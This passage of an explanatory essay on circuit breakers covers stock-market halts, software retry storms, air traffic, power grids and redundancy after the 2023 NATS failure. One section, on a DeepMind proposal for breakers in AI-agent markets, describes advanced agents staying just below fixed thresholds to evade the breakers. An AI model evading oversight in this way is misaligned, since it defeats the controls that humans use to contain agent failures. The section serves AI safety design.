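where σ is the volatility and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose the market is 2% above the threshold and its volatility is 1% an hour. The chance of a halt within the hour is 4.6%. If fear of the halt doubles the volatility, the chance rises to 32%. When the market is 5% above the threshold, the same doubling raises the chance from almost zero to only 1.2%. At half a percent above, it raises the chance from 62% to 80%, because a halt was already likely. The model produces the same pattern, in which the magnet effect is negligible far from the threshold, grows as the market approaches, and disappears at the threshold itself.

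The effect is stronger when pessimists hold less of the wealth, because the price starts higher and has further to fall. If they held half of the wealth in the example above, the price would start at about $100 and could fall only 5%.

The basic version of the model exaggerates the danger of a short pause, because its market stays closed until the final payout. An investor who can't trade for 15 minutes takes much less risk. The mechanism therefore fits China's 7% threshold and the American 20% threshold, which close the market for the day, better than the American 7% threshold, which only pauses trading. The US market has never reached the 20% threshold, so nobody has seen how traders behave near it.

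To test their predictions, the researchers used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as this distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading volume increased. These results agree with the model.

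But the test has a serious weakness, because bad news raises volatility and volume with or without a circuit breaker. The MWCB Working Group counts only five days under the current rules on which the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. Most of the evidence from very close to the threshold therefore comes from a period of eight trading days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

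In their 2017 draft, Chen and colleagues concluded that a circuit breaker leaves investors worse off because it stops them from sharing risk when they most need to. In the published version, they found that a halt harms investors if they trade mainly to share risk, but can help them if they trade mainly because of mistaken beliefs, since it can prevent bad bets.

Even within the model, a circuit breaker can reduce some kinds of volatility. In the 2017 draft, a tighter threshold made the largest daily price ranges rarer, but it made medium-sized ones more common and increased volatility on a typical day. A regulator mainly worried about a single disastrous day might accept that trade-off.

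### When only part of a market stops

On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply at the opening after a fall in China. The S&P 500 never fell by more than about 5.3%, so the market-wide halt did not trigger. But the SEC later counted 1,278 halts in 471 individual shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell 26%, about five times as much as the index.

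Halting one share protects its buyers and sellers, but also removes a price that other traders need. Arbitrage, for example, normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but market makers can't do it safely when some of those shares are not trading. Suppose a fund holds ten shares in equal amounts by value, and four are halted. If those four might reopen anywhere between their last price and 20% below it, the fund could be worth up to 8% less than its last known value. A cautious market maker will lower its bid by that much or stop trading. The fund's price then falls to the edge of its own band and triggers another halt.

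The same problem can affect the index that triggers a market-wide halt. On 16 March 2020, the S&P 500 crossed the 7% threshold one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions.

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Automatic safeguards at CME paused trading in sterling futures, but no halt applied to direct trading between banks and other dealers, which makes up most currency trading. Many dealers' programs used the futures price as a reference. When it disappeared, some of them widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or stopped quoting. Central bankers who investigated for the Bank for International Settlements found no single cause but counted the loss of the reference price as one of several things that made the fall worse.

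In 2010, by contrast, futures paused while shares kept trading, and the futures market recovered. The outcomes may have differed because the 2010 pause lasted only five seconds and came in the middle of the American afternoon, when many buyers were at their desks, while the 2016 halt came at the quietest time of day for trading in sterling. But many individual shares kept falling after the futures recovered, so the partial halt in 2010 did not protect the whole market.

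Regulators also argued in 2010 about the New York Stock Exchange's practice of pausing automatic trading in a stock when its price moved too quickly, so that more orders could arrive. Critics said sell orders went to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers. Defenders said the pause attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies had fallen from 79% in 2005 to 25% in 2009, according to the CFTC and SEC, so most trading in those companies could continue elsewhere during a pause.

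Markets that coordinate their halts can still stop at slightly different times. In March 2020, CME staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing about each share-market halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders traded around 4,400 contracts during these delays. Since October 2020, the futures market has reopened five minutes before the share market so that traders have a reference price when shares restart.

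### The four halts of March 2020

US markets had gone more than 22 years without a market-wide halt when the COVID-19 pandemic set off four within ten days, all at the 7% threshold.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500's lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
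| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices became steadier after the reopening, and the opening and reopening auctions together drew about the same volume of orders as January's opening auctions. Far more individual stocks then paused for rising too fast than for falling too fast, except on 18 March, when the numbers were similar.

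It also found no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell by 6.1%, then rebounded without reaching 7%. On the other days it fell past 7%, trading halted and resumed, and the index settled at levels unrelated to the 13% threshold. In 2016, an advisory committee to the SEC had proposed raising the first threshold to 10%, partly because of what had happened in China. After March 2020, the one person who belonged to both groups no longer saw a need for the change.

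Three of the four halts are poor tests of a magnet effect, however. They began within six minutes of the opening, after futures had hit their overnight limit, so most of the bad news had arrived while the share market was closed. On 16 March, traders had only one second in which to rush to sell. Early halts also seem more calming than they are, because prices usually become steadier after the first minutes of trading anyway.

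On 18 March, the market slid for about two hours before the halt. Just before trading stopped, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to January's in most groups of shares. This suggests that traders were not fleeing the market, but it raises the question of why a halt was needed. Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

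Two other studies reached broadly positive conclusions with some reservations. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose immediately after trading resumed. It concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market because trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, announced similar findings in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to Investment Executive, the federation's researchers found that returns stabilised and prices became more informative, but that trading became more expensive because the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

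These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Buyers returned, and market makers charged more to trade with them. Whether that counts as calming the market depends on whether one cares more about the direction of prices or the cost of trading.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Halts happen only after extreme falls, and many extreme falls reverse on their own. If 60% of such falls would have reversed anyway, a recovery after 60% of halts is no evidence that halts work. Ideally, researchers would compare days when the market fell just over 7%, enough to trigger a halt, with days when it fell just under 7%. But the S&P 500 has fallen that far during a trading day only 16 times since 1962, and most of those days came before the current rule.

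A market-wide halt also stops every share at once, so no shares are still trading for comparison. Comparing trading before and after a halt misses the magnet effect, which would have changed prices before the halt began.

Comparing countries doesn't settle whether trading halts calm a falling market or speed its fall. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that some countries with strict trading halts in 1987, including France, Switzerland and Israel, had some of the largest total losses. But countries may adopt strict rules because their markets are volatile, and a 15-minute pause can't prevent losses that build up over several days.

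There is far more data on single shares, but the findings conflict. Ordinary Chinese shares have daily price limits, and trading can continue at the limit price but not beyond it. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading cooled as shares approached their limits, the opposite of a magnet effect. It also cites research on the Tehran stock exchange that did find a magnet effect, to which institutional investors contributed more than others. A limit on one share differs from a halt of the whole market because an investor who needs cash can still sell something else, so the Chinese result doesn't rule out a magnet effect in January 2016.

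In a simulation, researchers can run the same crash with and without a halt, which gives them the comparison that real markets lack. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) did this with simulated traders and a burst of mistaken sell orders. A price limit and a full halt worked about equally well when they used the same range and time window. But under some settings, sell orders piled up at the price limit and held back the recovery. The simulated traders did not try to sell before a halt, so the experiment could not produce the magnet effect that Chen and colleagues describe.

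How a market restarts may be easier to study than whether it should stop. In March 2020, some exchanges extended a fund's reopening auction if the auction price was too far from a reference price, and widened the permitted range with each extension. Funds on those exchanges were less likely to need another pause within 30 minutes than funds on Nasdaq. Nasdaq had no such rule for these auctions at the time but has since adopted one. The exchanges list different funds, which could explain part of the difference.

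### Price, speed or depth as the trigger

A fixed percentage threshold triggers more often in a more volatile market. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, the formula above gives a 5% threshold almost no chance of triggering on a given day. If the standard deviation is 2.5%, the chance is 4.6%, or about once every 22 trading days. Chen therefore recommends wider thresholds in more volatile markets such as China's.

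An exchange could also adjust the threshold as volatility changes. A rule set at five standard deviations would trigger at 5% in the calm market and 12.5% in the volatile one. This would avoid repeated halts during a long crisis but also allow much larger losses before the first halt.

Other triggers, such as those for CME's brief futures pauses, respond to volatility over very short periods. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes these pauses as a check on prices that go "too far, too fast". They can interrupt a crash that lasts seconds, but they would be unlikely to stop a slide as slow as the one on 18 March 2020.

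A fast price movement can be the right response to news, though. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied E-mini halts that began immediately after economic data releases. They compared the price change across each halt with the change implied by other observable prices. The futures price was systematically wrong and usually moved too far. They argue that simple halt rules are easy to understand but can stop the market from pricing news when it arrives.

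A third possibility is to base halts on liquidity itself. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a halt that begins when liquidity becomes too low, and treats price bands like Nasdaq's as a substitute that is easier to implement. A liquidity trigger would probably have stopped trading on 6 May 2010, when standing buy orders for E-minis had almost disappeared just before the pause. It probably would not have done so on 18 March 2020, when the quantities on offer just before the halt were close to normal for most shares.

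A halt triggered by a thin order book would also be easier to manipulate. Navinder Sarao filled the E-mini order book with sell orders he never meant to trade, and such orders can make a market look deeper than it is. A firm that wanted a halt could bring one closer by cancelling its own orders, which costs it almost nothing. One advantage of the present rule is that moving the whole S&P 500 by 7% is far more expensive. An exchange could require both a large price fall and a thin order book before stopping trade. Halts would then be harder to predict, which might weaken the rush to sell before one but would also make it harder for investors to prepare.

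## What do circuit breakers look like outside markets?

A software circuit breaker usually sits inside one program and stops only that program's calls to another program that keeps failing, whereas an exchange that halts trading stops everyone in its market. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the idea.

Suppose an online shop calls a payment service that has stopped answering. Each checkout holds memory and a connection while it waits for a reply. Once the shop runs out of connections, even customers who only want to browse can't use it. A circuit breaker makes the calls fail immediately, so the rest of the shop keeps working.

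Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, named after an electrical circuit, which carries current when it is closed:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. Too many within a set period open it.
- Open: every call fails at once, without reaching the service, until a timer runs out.
- Half-open: a few trial calls go through. If they succeed, the breaker closes. If any fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

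The half-open state keeps calls from flooding a recovering service. The timer is hard to set because a long one blocks calls after the fault is gone, and a short one can make the breaker switch repeatedly between states.

A breaker can also make a small failure bigger. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, gives the example of a database split alphabetically into three parts, where only the A–H part is overloaded. If the parts get equal traffic, a third of all calls fail. A breaker that trips when 25% of calls fail also blocks the two-thirds that would have worked, while one that trips at 50% does nothing. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, concludes that breakers "turn partial failures into complete failures". A separate breaker for each part would avoid this, but the calling program often doesn't know how the service is divided.

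### An overload that outlasts its cause

Programs usually retry a failed call, which helps after a brief fault but makes an overload worse. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. Clients wait one second for a reply and try up to three times. If a fault stops the service for half a second, 450 requests pile up, and the spare capacity clears them in about five seconds.

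Now suppose the fault lasts three seconds. Clients retry, and by the third second 2,700 requests a second are arriving. They fill the service's queue, which holds 5,000. When the service recovers, it handles its full 1,000 requests a second, so each request waits five seconds, and by then the client has given up. Because every reply comes too late, every client uses all three attempts, and 2,700 requests a second keep arriving even though the fault is over.

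To escape, the number of new requests has to fall below

capacity / attempts per request = 1,000 / 3 ≈ 333 a second.

At 300 a second, the queue shrinks by 100 a second. After 40 seconds the wait drops below one second, replies arrive in time, and the retries stop. Servers that crash when overloaded need an even larger cut in traffic. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy at any moment, the load must fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

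Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A trigger, such as the three-second fault, starts a metastable failure, and a sustaining effect, such as the retries, keeps it going after the trigger is gone. The example service is stable below 333 requests a second and vulnerable between 333 and 1,000, where it works well until something disturbs it. Charapko (2024) uses a similar example of a service with a capacity of 1,000 and a normal load of 750, where the load must drop below 500 for the service to recover.

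Operators deliberately run systems in the vulnerable range because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the system as a whole can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

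Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These included at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers shed load (deliberately turned requests away) in over 55%. The load-shedding figure partly reflects how the researchers chose cases, because they treated heavy load shedding as one sign of a metastable failure. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so the study shows that the pattern is serious but not how common it is.

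*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop between a client that retries to get its request answered and a server that works through its queue to clear it. Each would settle down alone, but the retries lengthen the queue and the long queue causes more retries. The two trading programs were unstable in the same way, with prices in place of requests. In the paper's simulation, the server could handle 35 requests per step against a normal load of 30, but after a large enough surge its backlog grew without limit.

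### Retry limits and load shedding

A limit on retries can let the example service recover by itself. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a rule that lets each client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. This holds the worst-case load to about 1.1 times normal, compared with almost three times under a limit of three attempts alone. With 900 new requests a second, at most 990 arrive in total, just below capacity. A full queue shrinks by 10 requests a second, and replies are on time again after about seven minutes.

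Load shedding is faster. If the service rejects new requests whenever 500 are waiting, no accepted request waits more than half a second. The service then answers 1,000 requests a second in time, more than the 900 new ones, so the retries gradually stop. But this works only if rejecting a request takes little work. If it takes half as much work as answering one, rejecting 2,700 a second would need more than the service's whole capacity.

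Google therefore also has clients hold back requests themselves. Each client counts the requests it attempted and the ones the service accepted over the past two minutes, and stops a new request with probability

max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1)),

where K is usually 2. A client that attempted 1,000 requests and had 300 accepted would stop about 40% of new ones. Google's services also reject unimportant requests first, so a batch job that can wait an hour gives way to a customer.

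Retry limits need coordination when services call each other in layers. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a chain of five layers that each try three times, so one customer's request can become 3⁵ = 243 requests at the database. Amazon therefore usually retries at a single layer. It also prefers retry limits to breakers, because a breaker switches a system between two modes, which makes testing harder and can delay recovery. Its software gives each client a supply of tokens and uses one for each retry. When the tokens run out, the client can retry only at a fixed slow rate. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) compares this with a breaker that blocks retries but always allows first attempts, which would keep most of a partly working database available.

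Backoff, which means waiting longer before each new attempt, removed the failure in a simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, where the server could handle all new requests once the retries thinned out. It does not help when new clients keep arriving faster than a service can answer. This is consistent with Brooker's (2022) argument that deferring load cannot fix a long overload.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues think it is even better to answer original requests before retries. Google's servers treat both alike, because a retry often reaches another server with spare capacity. This policy makes sense when a few servers are overloaded, but much less when all of them are.

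### Holding back aircraft, cars and orders

Air traffic managers reduce demand on an overloaded airport by keeping aircraft on the ground. In a ground stop, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds flights bound for the affected airport at their departure airports. For longer capacity shortages it uses a ground delay programme, which gives each flight a later departure time so that arrivals match what the runways can handle.

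Suppose an airport that can handle 60 landings an hour expects 50 an hour, and fog cuts its capacity to 30 for two hours. A backlog of 40 flights builds up, then clears at 10 an hour over the next four hours. The delays total 120 hours across 300 flights. A ground delay programme moves the waiting from the air to the gate, where planes burn little fuel and don't have to divert, but it doesn't reduce the total delay. If the fog lifts early, a flight still at a gate two hours away can't use the free runway. The programme's benefit is hard to measure because no busy airport would go without such controls on a foggy day for comparison.

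Ramp meters are traffic lights that let cars onto a motorway a few at a time. In 2000 Minnesota's legislature tested their effect by having about 430 of them around Minneapolis and St Paul switched off for six weeks. The consultancy Cambridge Systematics found that the motorways then carried 9% less traffic, journeys on them took 22% longer, and crashes rose 26% after allowing for the season. The state turned the meters back on but limited waits at local ramps to four minutes, because drivers had resented the queues.

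Traffic signals can protect a crowded district in the same way. Suppose 100 drivers a minute finish their trips when the district has 3,000 cars, but only 60 when it has 5,000, in line with the loss of flow that Geroliminis and Daganzo measured in Yokohama. If 80 cars a minute enter, the number of cars falls in the first case and rises in the second. The district, like the overloaded service, can therefore stay congested after a surge even when demand returns to normal. Letting in only 50 cars a minute would start to clear it. Zurich uses signals around the city for this purpose. The cars held outside need enough road to queue without blocking other junctions.

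In logistics, a cap can catch a mistyped or runaway order, but it can also leave shelves empty when demand really jumps. In the beer game, a spending cap saved a lot in some runs and little in others. Smoothing is gentler. If sales vary independently from week to week, the forecast stays fixed, and the program corrects only a fraction β of the gap between its stock and its target each week, then

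Var(orders) / Var(sales) = β / (2 − β).

If a shop's orders correct the whole gap between its stock and its target, they vary as much as its sales. If they correct only a quarter of the gap, the variance of orders falls to a seventh of the variance of sales. This makes the supplier's work steadier, partly because the shop absorbs more of the variation. The gap swings about 50% more widely, so the shop needs a larger buffer.

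### When a protective device spreads the failure

The relays that protect power lines can start a cascade in the same way, by moving load to lines that cannot carry it. One common type divides the voltage on a line by the current and disconnects the line when the result is low, which normally indicates a short circuit. A heavily loaded line in a weak grid can also give a low result. For example, if the voltage falls by 10% and the current rises by 25%, the ratio drops by 28%.

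On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio failed after touching trees, and other lines took on their load. At 4:05:57 p.m. a relay disconnected a major line, Sammis–Star, although it had no short circuit. The US–Canada task force identified this as the point where a local problem became a cascade. Within about seven minutes, lines and generators disconnected across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and some 50 million people lost power. US rules later required relays on major lines to tolerate 150% of the line's rated load, which gives operators time to act but leaves the line hotter for longer.

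Disconnecting customers can destabilise a grid too. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds as equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, some data centres' power systems counted the dips and switched to backup after three dips within a minute. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts almost at once. Voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to disconnect equipment that supports the voltage.

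The grid kept running, so this was not a cascading failure. Each data centre disconnected to protect its computers, as designed, but many had similar settings and reacted to the same voltage dips. Staff had to reconnect them by hand, which made it less likely that all the demand would return at once. If a larger group of data centres disconnected together, they could cause a more dangerous voltage surge, much as generators did in Iberia in 2025 when they disconnected to protect themselves. Having each site switch after a small random delay would spread the change out, but the sites that waited longest would rely on their batteries for longer.

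### Where can a system safely stop?

These cases differ in what happens to the stopped parts and to everything around them.

| What stops | While it is stopped | What a restart needs |
|---|---|---|
| Halted shares | They stay intact, but owners cannot sell and other traders lose a price | Time to collect orders for an auction |
| Grounded aircraft | They are safe, but fill gates and use up crews' legal working hours | Spaced departures |
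| Aircraft in flight | They cannot stop, and circling burns fuel | A free runway within reach |
| Cars in a lane | They block other traffic, including emergency vehicles | A clear road ahead |
| Perishable stock | It spoils | Buyers for the old stock, or fresh supplies |

A breaker therefore needs a safe stopped state, a condition in which the system can rest without causing further harm. Let S be how long it can rest that way, and D how long people or programs need to deal with the problem. The first requirement is

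D ≤ S.

An aircraft with enough fuel to circle for 40 minutes can't wait out an hour-long runway closure. On 11 September 2001, the FAA stopped take-offs nationwide at about 9:25 a.m. and roughly 20 minutes later ordered some 4,500 aircraft already in the air to land. Clearing the airspace took until shortly after noon, and controllers had to keep working throughout.

Safety also depends on how many parts stop at once, as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan showed. Disconnecting a power line makes that line safe, but the grid is safe only if the other lines can carry its load.

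The second requirement concerns the restart. If normal load is n, the system releases its backlog at rate r, and its capacity after the stop is c, then

n + r ≤ c.

The foggy airport had 50 scheduled arrivals an hour and room for 60, so it could release at most 10 delayed flights an hour. If 60 were scheduled, the backlog would never clear unless airlines cancelled flights. Software can often reduce its backlog by discarding old requests that nobody is waiting for.

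A system that fails either test needs a way to slow down or finish its work safely instead of stopping completely. A shop can discount food before it spoils, and an air traffic centre that loses a computer can accept fewer new flights while it guides the ones it already has to the ground.

### Breakers for economies of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade services with one another. The paper argues that general intelligence may first emerge from many limited agents working together. It recommends that such agents trade inside a sandbox, an environment with controlled connections to the outside world.

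Signs of trouble, such as a jump in the number of transactions or one group taking over an unusual share of resources, would trigger the breakers. Responses would be tiered. A mild response would raise transaction fees or limit how often particular agents can act, and the most severe would pause all "non-essential" agent activity.

The tiers fit the experience with software well, because acting first on one group or submarket avoids turning a partial failure into a complete one. Speed limits and fees have different effects. If a speed limit stretches each round of a feedback loop from a millisecond to a second, people have a thousand times as long to act, but the disturbance still grows. A fee could push the gain below 1 by making some reactions unprofitable, or it could do nothing if panicking agents pay it anyway. Agents blocked in one submarket may also move their requests to another,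 which then needs the capacity to handle them.

A full pause depends on what counts as non-essential. An agent comparing prices can stop at any time, but one that has paid for medicine and not yet booked its delivery may not be able to stop safely. Tomašev and colleagues partly address this by asking for a way to track every task an agent has handed to others, and for safe procedures to resume work after an unwarranted stop. They would let the market return to full operation once somebody has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. It would be sensible to add a half-open stage, with a few agents or a low limit on transactions, because thousands of agents with unfinished tasks could otherwise restart at once.

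The sandbox makes a market easier to stop safely, because a market cut off from the outside has no lorries on the road when it pauses. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market's economic value comes from affecting the real world, so it will become harder to stop safely as it becomes more useful.

They also expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spacing out their transactions, and recommend hidden triggers that change over time. As with trading halts, a less predictable trigger would be harder to evade but also harder to prepare for. One compromise would be to hide the trigger but publish exactly what happens once it is tripped, so that every agent can plan how to stop.

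The proposal is a design, and its creators say many of its measures still need development. The software evidence suggests testing the mild tiers under real load before relying on the severe one. Google warns that code that rarely runs often doesn't work, and the code for a market-wide pause would rarely run.

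## How much protection does redundancy give?

If a control unit fails once in every 1,000 uses, and a second unit that fails independently can take over, both fail together once in a million uses (0.001 × 0.001). With a third such unit, all three would fail together once in a billion uses. This calculation assumes that no single cause can stop more than one unit.

Reliability engineers often correct it with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each unit's failures has a cause that stops the other unit too. If p is the chance that one unit fails, then

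P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, shared causes stop both units 50 times in a million uses, and separate failures that happen to coincide add 0.9, for a total of about 51. The pair is still about 20 times as reliable as a single unit, but it would be 1,000 times as reliable if the units failed independently. Adding a third unit exposed to the same shared causes reduces total failures only from 51 to 50 per million uses, while halving β reduces them to 26. Once a system has one backup, removing shared causes usually improves reliability more than adding copies.

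### What two units can have in common

Redundant units can fail together if they share a power supply, a room that floods, or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Separate rooms and power supplies remove some of these causes, but they don't protect against a mistake in the design.

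Software is particularly exposed to design mistakes. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, point out that hardware failures from physical wear can be independent, but software failures are not necessarily so. Two pumps of the same model rarely wear out on the same day, whereas two copies of a program usually compute the same wrong answer from the same input. For that kind of fault, β is close to 100% and the second copy adds almost no protection. Faults that depend on exact timing are an exception, because the copies may be in different states when the trigger occurs.

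β is hard to measure for a real system. In the example above, a shared cause stops both units only once in 20,000 uses, so an operator could easily go years without seeing it happen.

### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

At 8:32 a.m. on a public holiday, the air traffic company NATS received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Within about 20 seconds, the plan had stopped both the system that processes flight plans and its backup. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an independent panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator.

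The system extracted the part of each route in UK airspace and passed it to controllers. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added waypoints (named points along the route) to the airline's original plan. The program found where the flight entered UK airspace, then looked for an exit point that was also in the original plan. It rejected two candidates that were only in Eurocontrol's version. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was also in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

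The program therefore calculated that the flight left UK airspace long before entering it. It disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. That software had processed more than 15 million flight plans, none with this combination of waypoints.

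Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, and staff could enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 the system handled at busy times. Restarting the system did not help, because a separate message system kept the faulty plan at the front of its queue and sent it again after each reconnection.

NATS began restricting flights at 11 a.m. An on-call engineer, first contacted at 9:06, reached the site at 11:47 to carry out a full restart. The software's supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, joined the effort more than four hours after the failure and estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. By 1 p.m. NATS had cut the limit to 30 flights an hour for all UK airspace, with a few exemptions. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m., and the last restrictions ended at 6:03 p.m.

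The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some did not get home until the end of the week. The panel put the total cost at £75–100 million. It found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure, so disconnecting was safe for aircraft in the air.

NATS quickly added filters to keep similar plans out of the system. According to Airport Technology, it also wrote a new instruction for faster recovery and asked the supplier for a permanent software change. The panel wanted a more general remedy, in which the system sets aside any plan that would stop it and processes the rest. NATS objected that the software could not distinguish one faulty plan from many, so stopping was the safest response. This is a reasonable argument for stopping the first system, but a weaker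 one for passing the same plan to the second. The supplier agreed in discussions that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented this.

Tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 software would have sent the faulty plan to staff and continued working. The supplier rewrote the software in 2021 to support a change in how flights use upper airspace, and the new version lacked the check that would have caught the error. A backup with the 2018 version might therefore have kept running, although it might also have mishandled other flights after the airspace change.

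The panel also asked NATS to review where it uses different software in its main and backup systems. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) marks that review as complete but gives no details of the findings. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) reports that all 34 of the panel's recommendations are now complete or part of continuing practice.

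### Do independently written programs fail independently?

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program without consulting each other, to avoid making identical mistakes. The versions run side by side, and if they disagree, the system can take the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million randomly generated cases.

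The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes came from parts of the problem that were easy to misunderstand. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° if they do, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Shared failures occurred across both universities, and several faults in the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also appeared in others.

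The results still show a large benefit from diversity. The published counts imply that two versions picked at random both failed in about 13 cases per million. Two identical copies would both have failed in about 700 per million, and two independent programs in fewer than one. In the beta-factor model, writing the program twice reduced β from 100% to about 2%. When three versions voted, the average failure rate was about 40 per million.

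Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the programs were small, that students wrote them without a disciplined process, and that testing was inadequate. They also cited a later UCLA experiment that used stricter rules and six programming languages and found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The later UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not reported a test of independence. Two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and then one cannot back up the other. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers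 less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had tested 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

The reply is convincing on independence, but the shared fraction could be very different in industrial software. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested and did not claim that the method never works. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, and his co-authors Cai and Vouk later called reliability and fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

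The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is a failure too. Which view is more useful depends on whether the system can stop safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two separately written programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the signals red. Detecting the error was enough there because trains can wait at a red light, whereas NATS needed its backup to keep working.

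### Equipment, designs and capacity

| Form of redundancy | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate equipment | One unit breaks, loses power or burns | A design fault or bad input that stops every copy |
| Diverse designs | A mistake in one design | A mistake in the shared specification, or one that several designers make |
| Spare capacity | One part stops and its load moves to others | An error that stops every part, or a surge that uses up the spare capacity everywhere |

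Identical equipment can provide spare capacity if it normally runs far enough below its limit, like the four power lines described earlier. If two servers share a load, each must normally use no more than half its capacity so that either can carry the whole load if the other fails. Counting the machines is therefore not enough to establish that a system is protected, and an operator can lose this protection just because traffic grows.

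Spreading the work across more copies of a system does not weaken an error they all share. In 2023 one flight plan stopped two NATS systems in 20 seconds. At that rate, eight more copies would have kept NATS running for about another 80 seconds.

The staff who entered plans by hand were a diverse backup because the software fault could not stop them, but they could handle less than a tenth of the normal load. A backup therefore needs enough capacity as well as independence. The same requirement applies to proposals for one bank to take over another's functions.

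### The costs, and the faults that diversity adds

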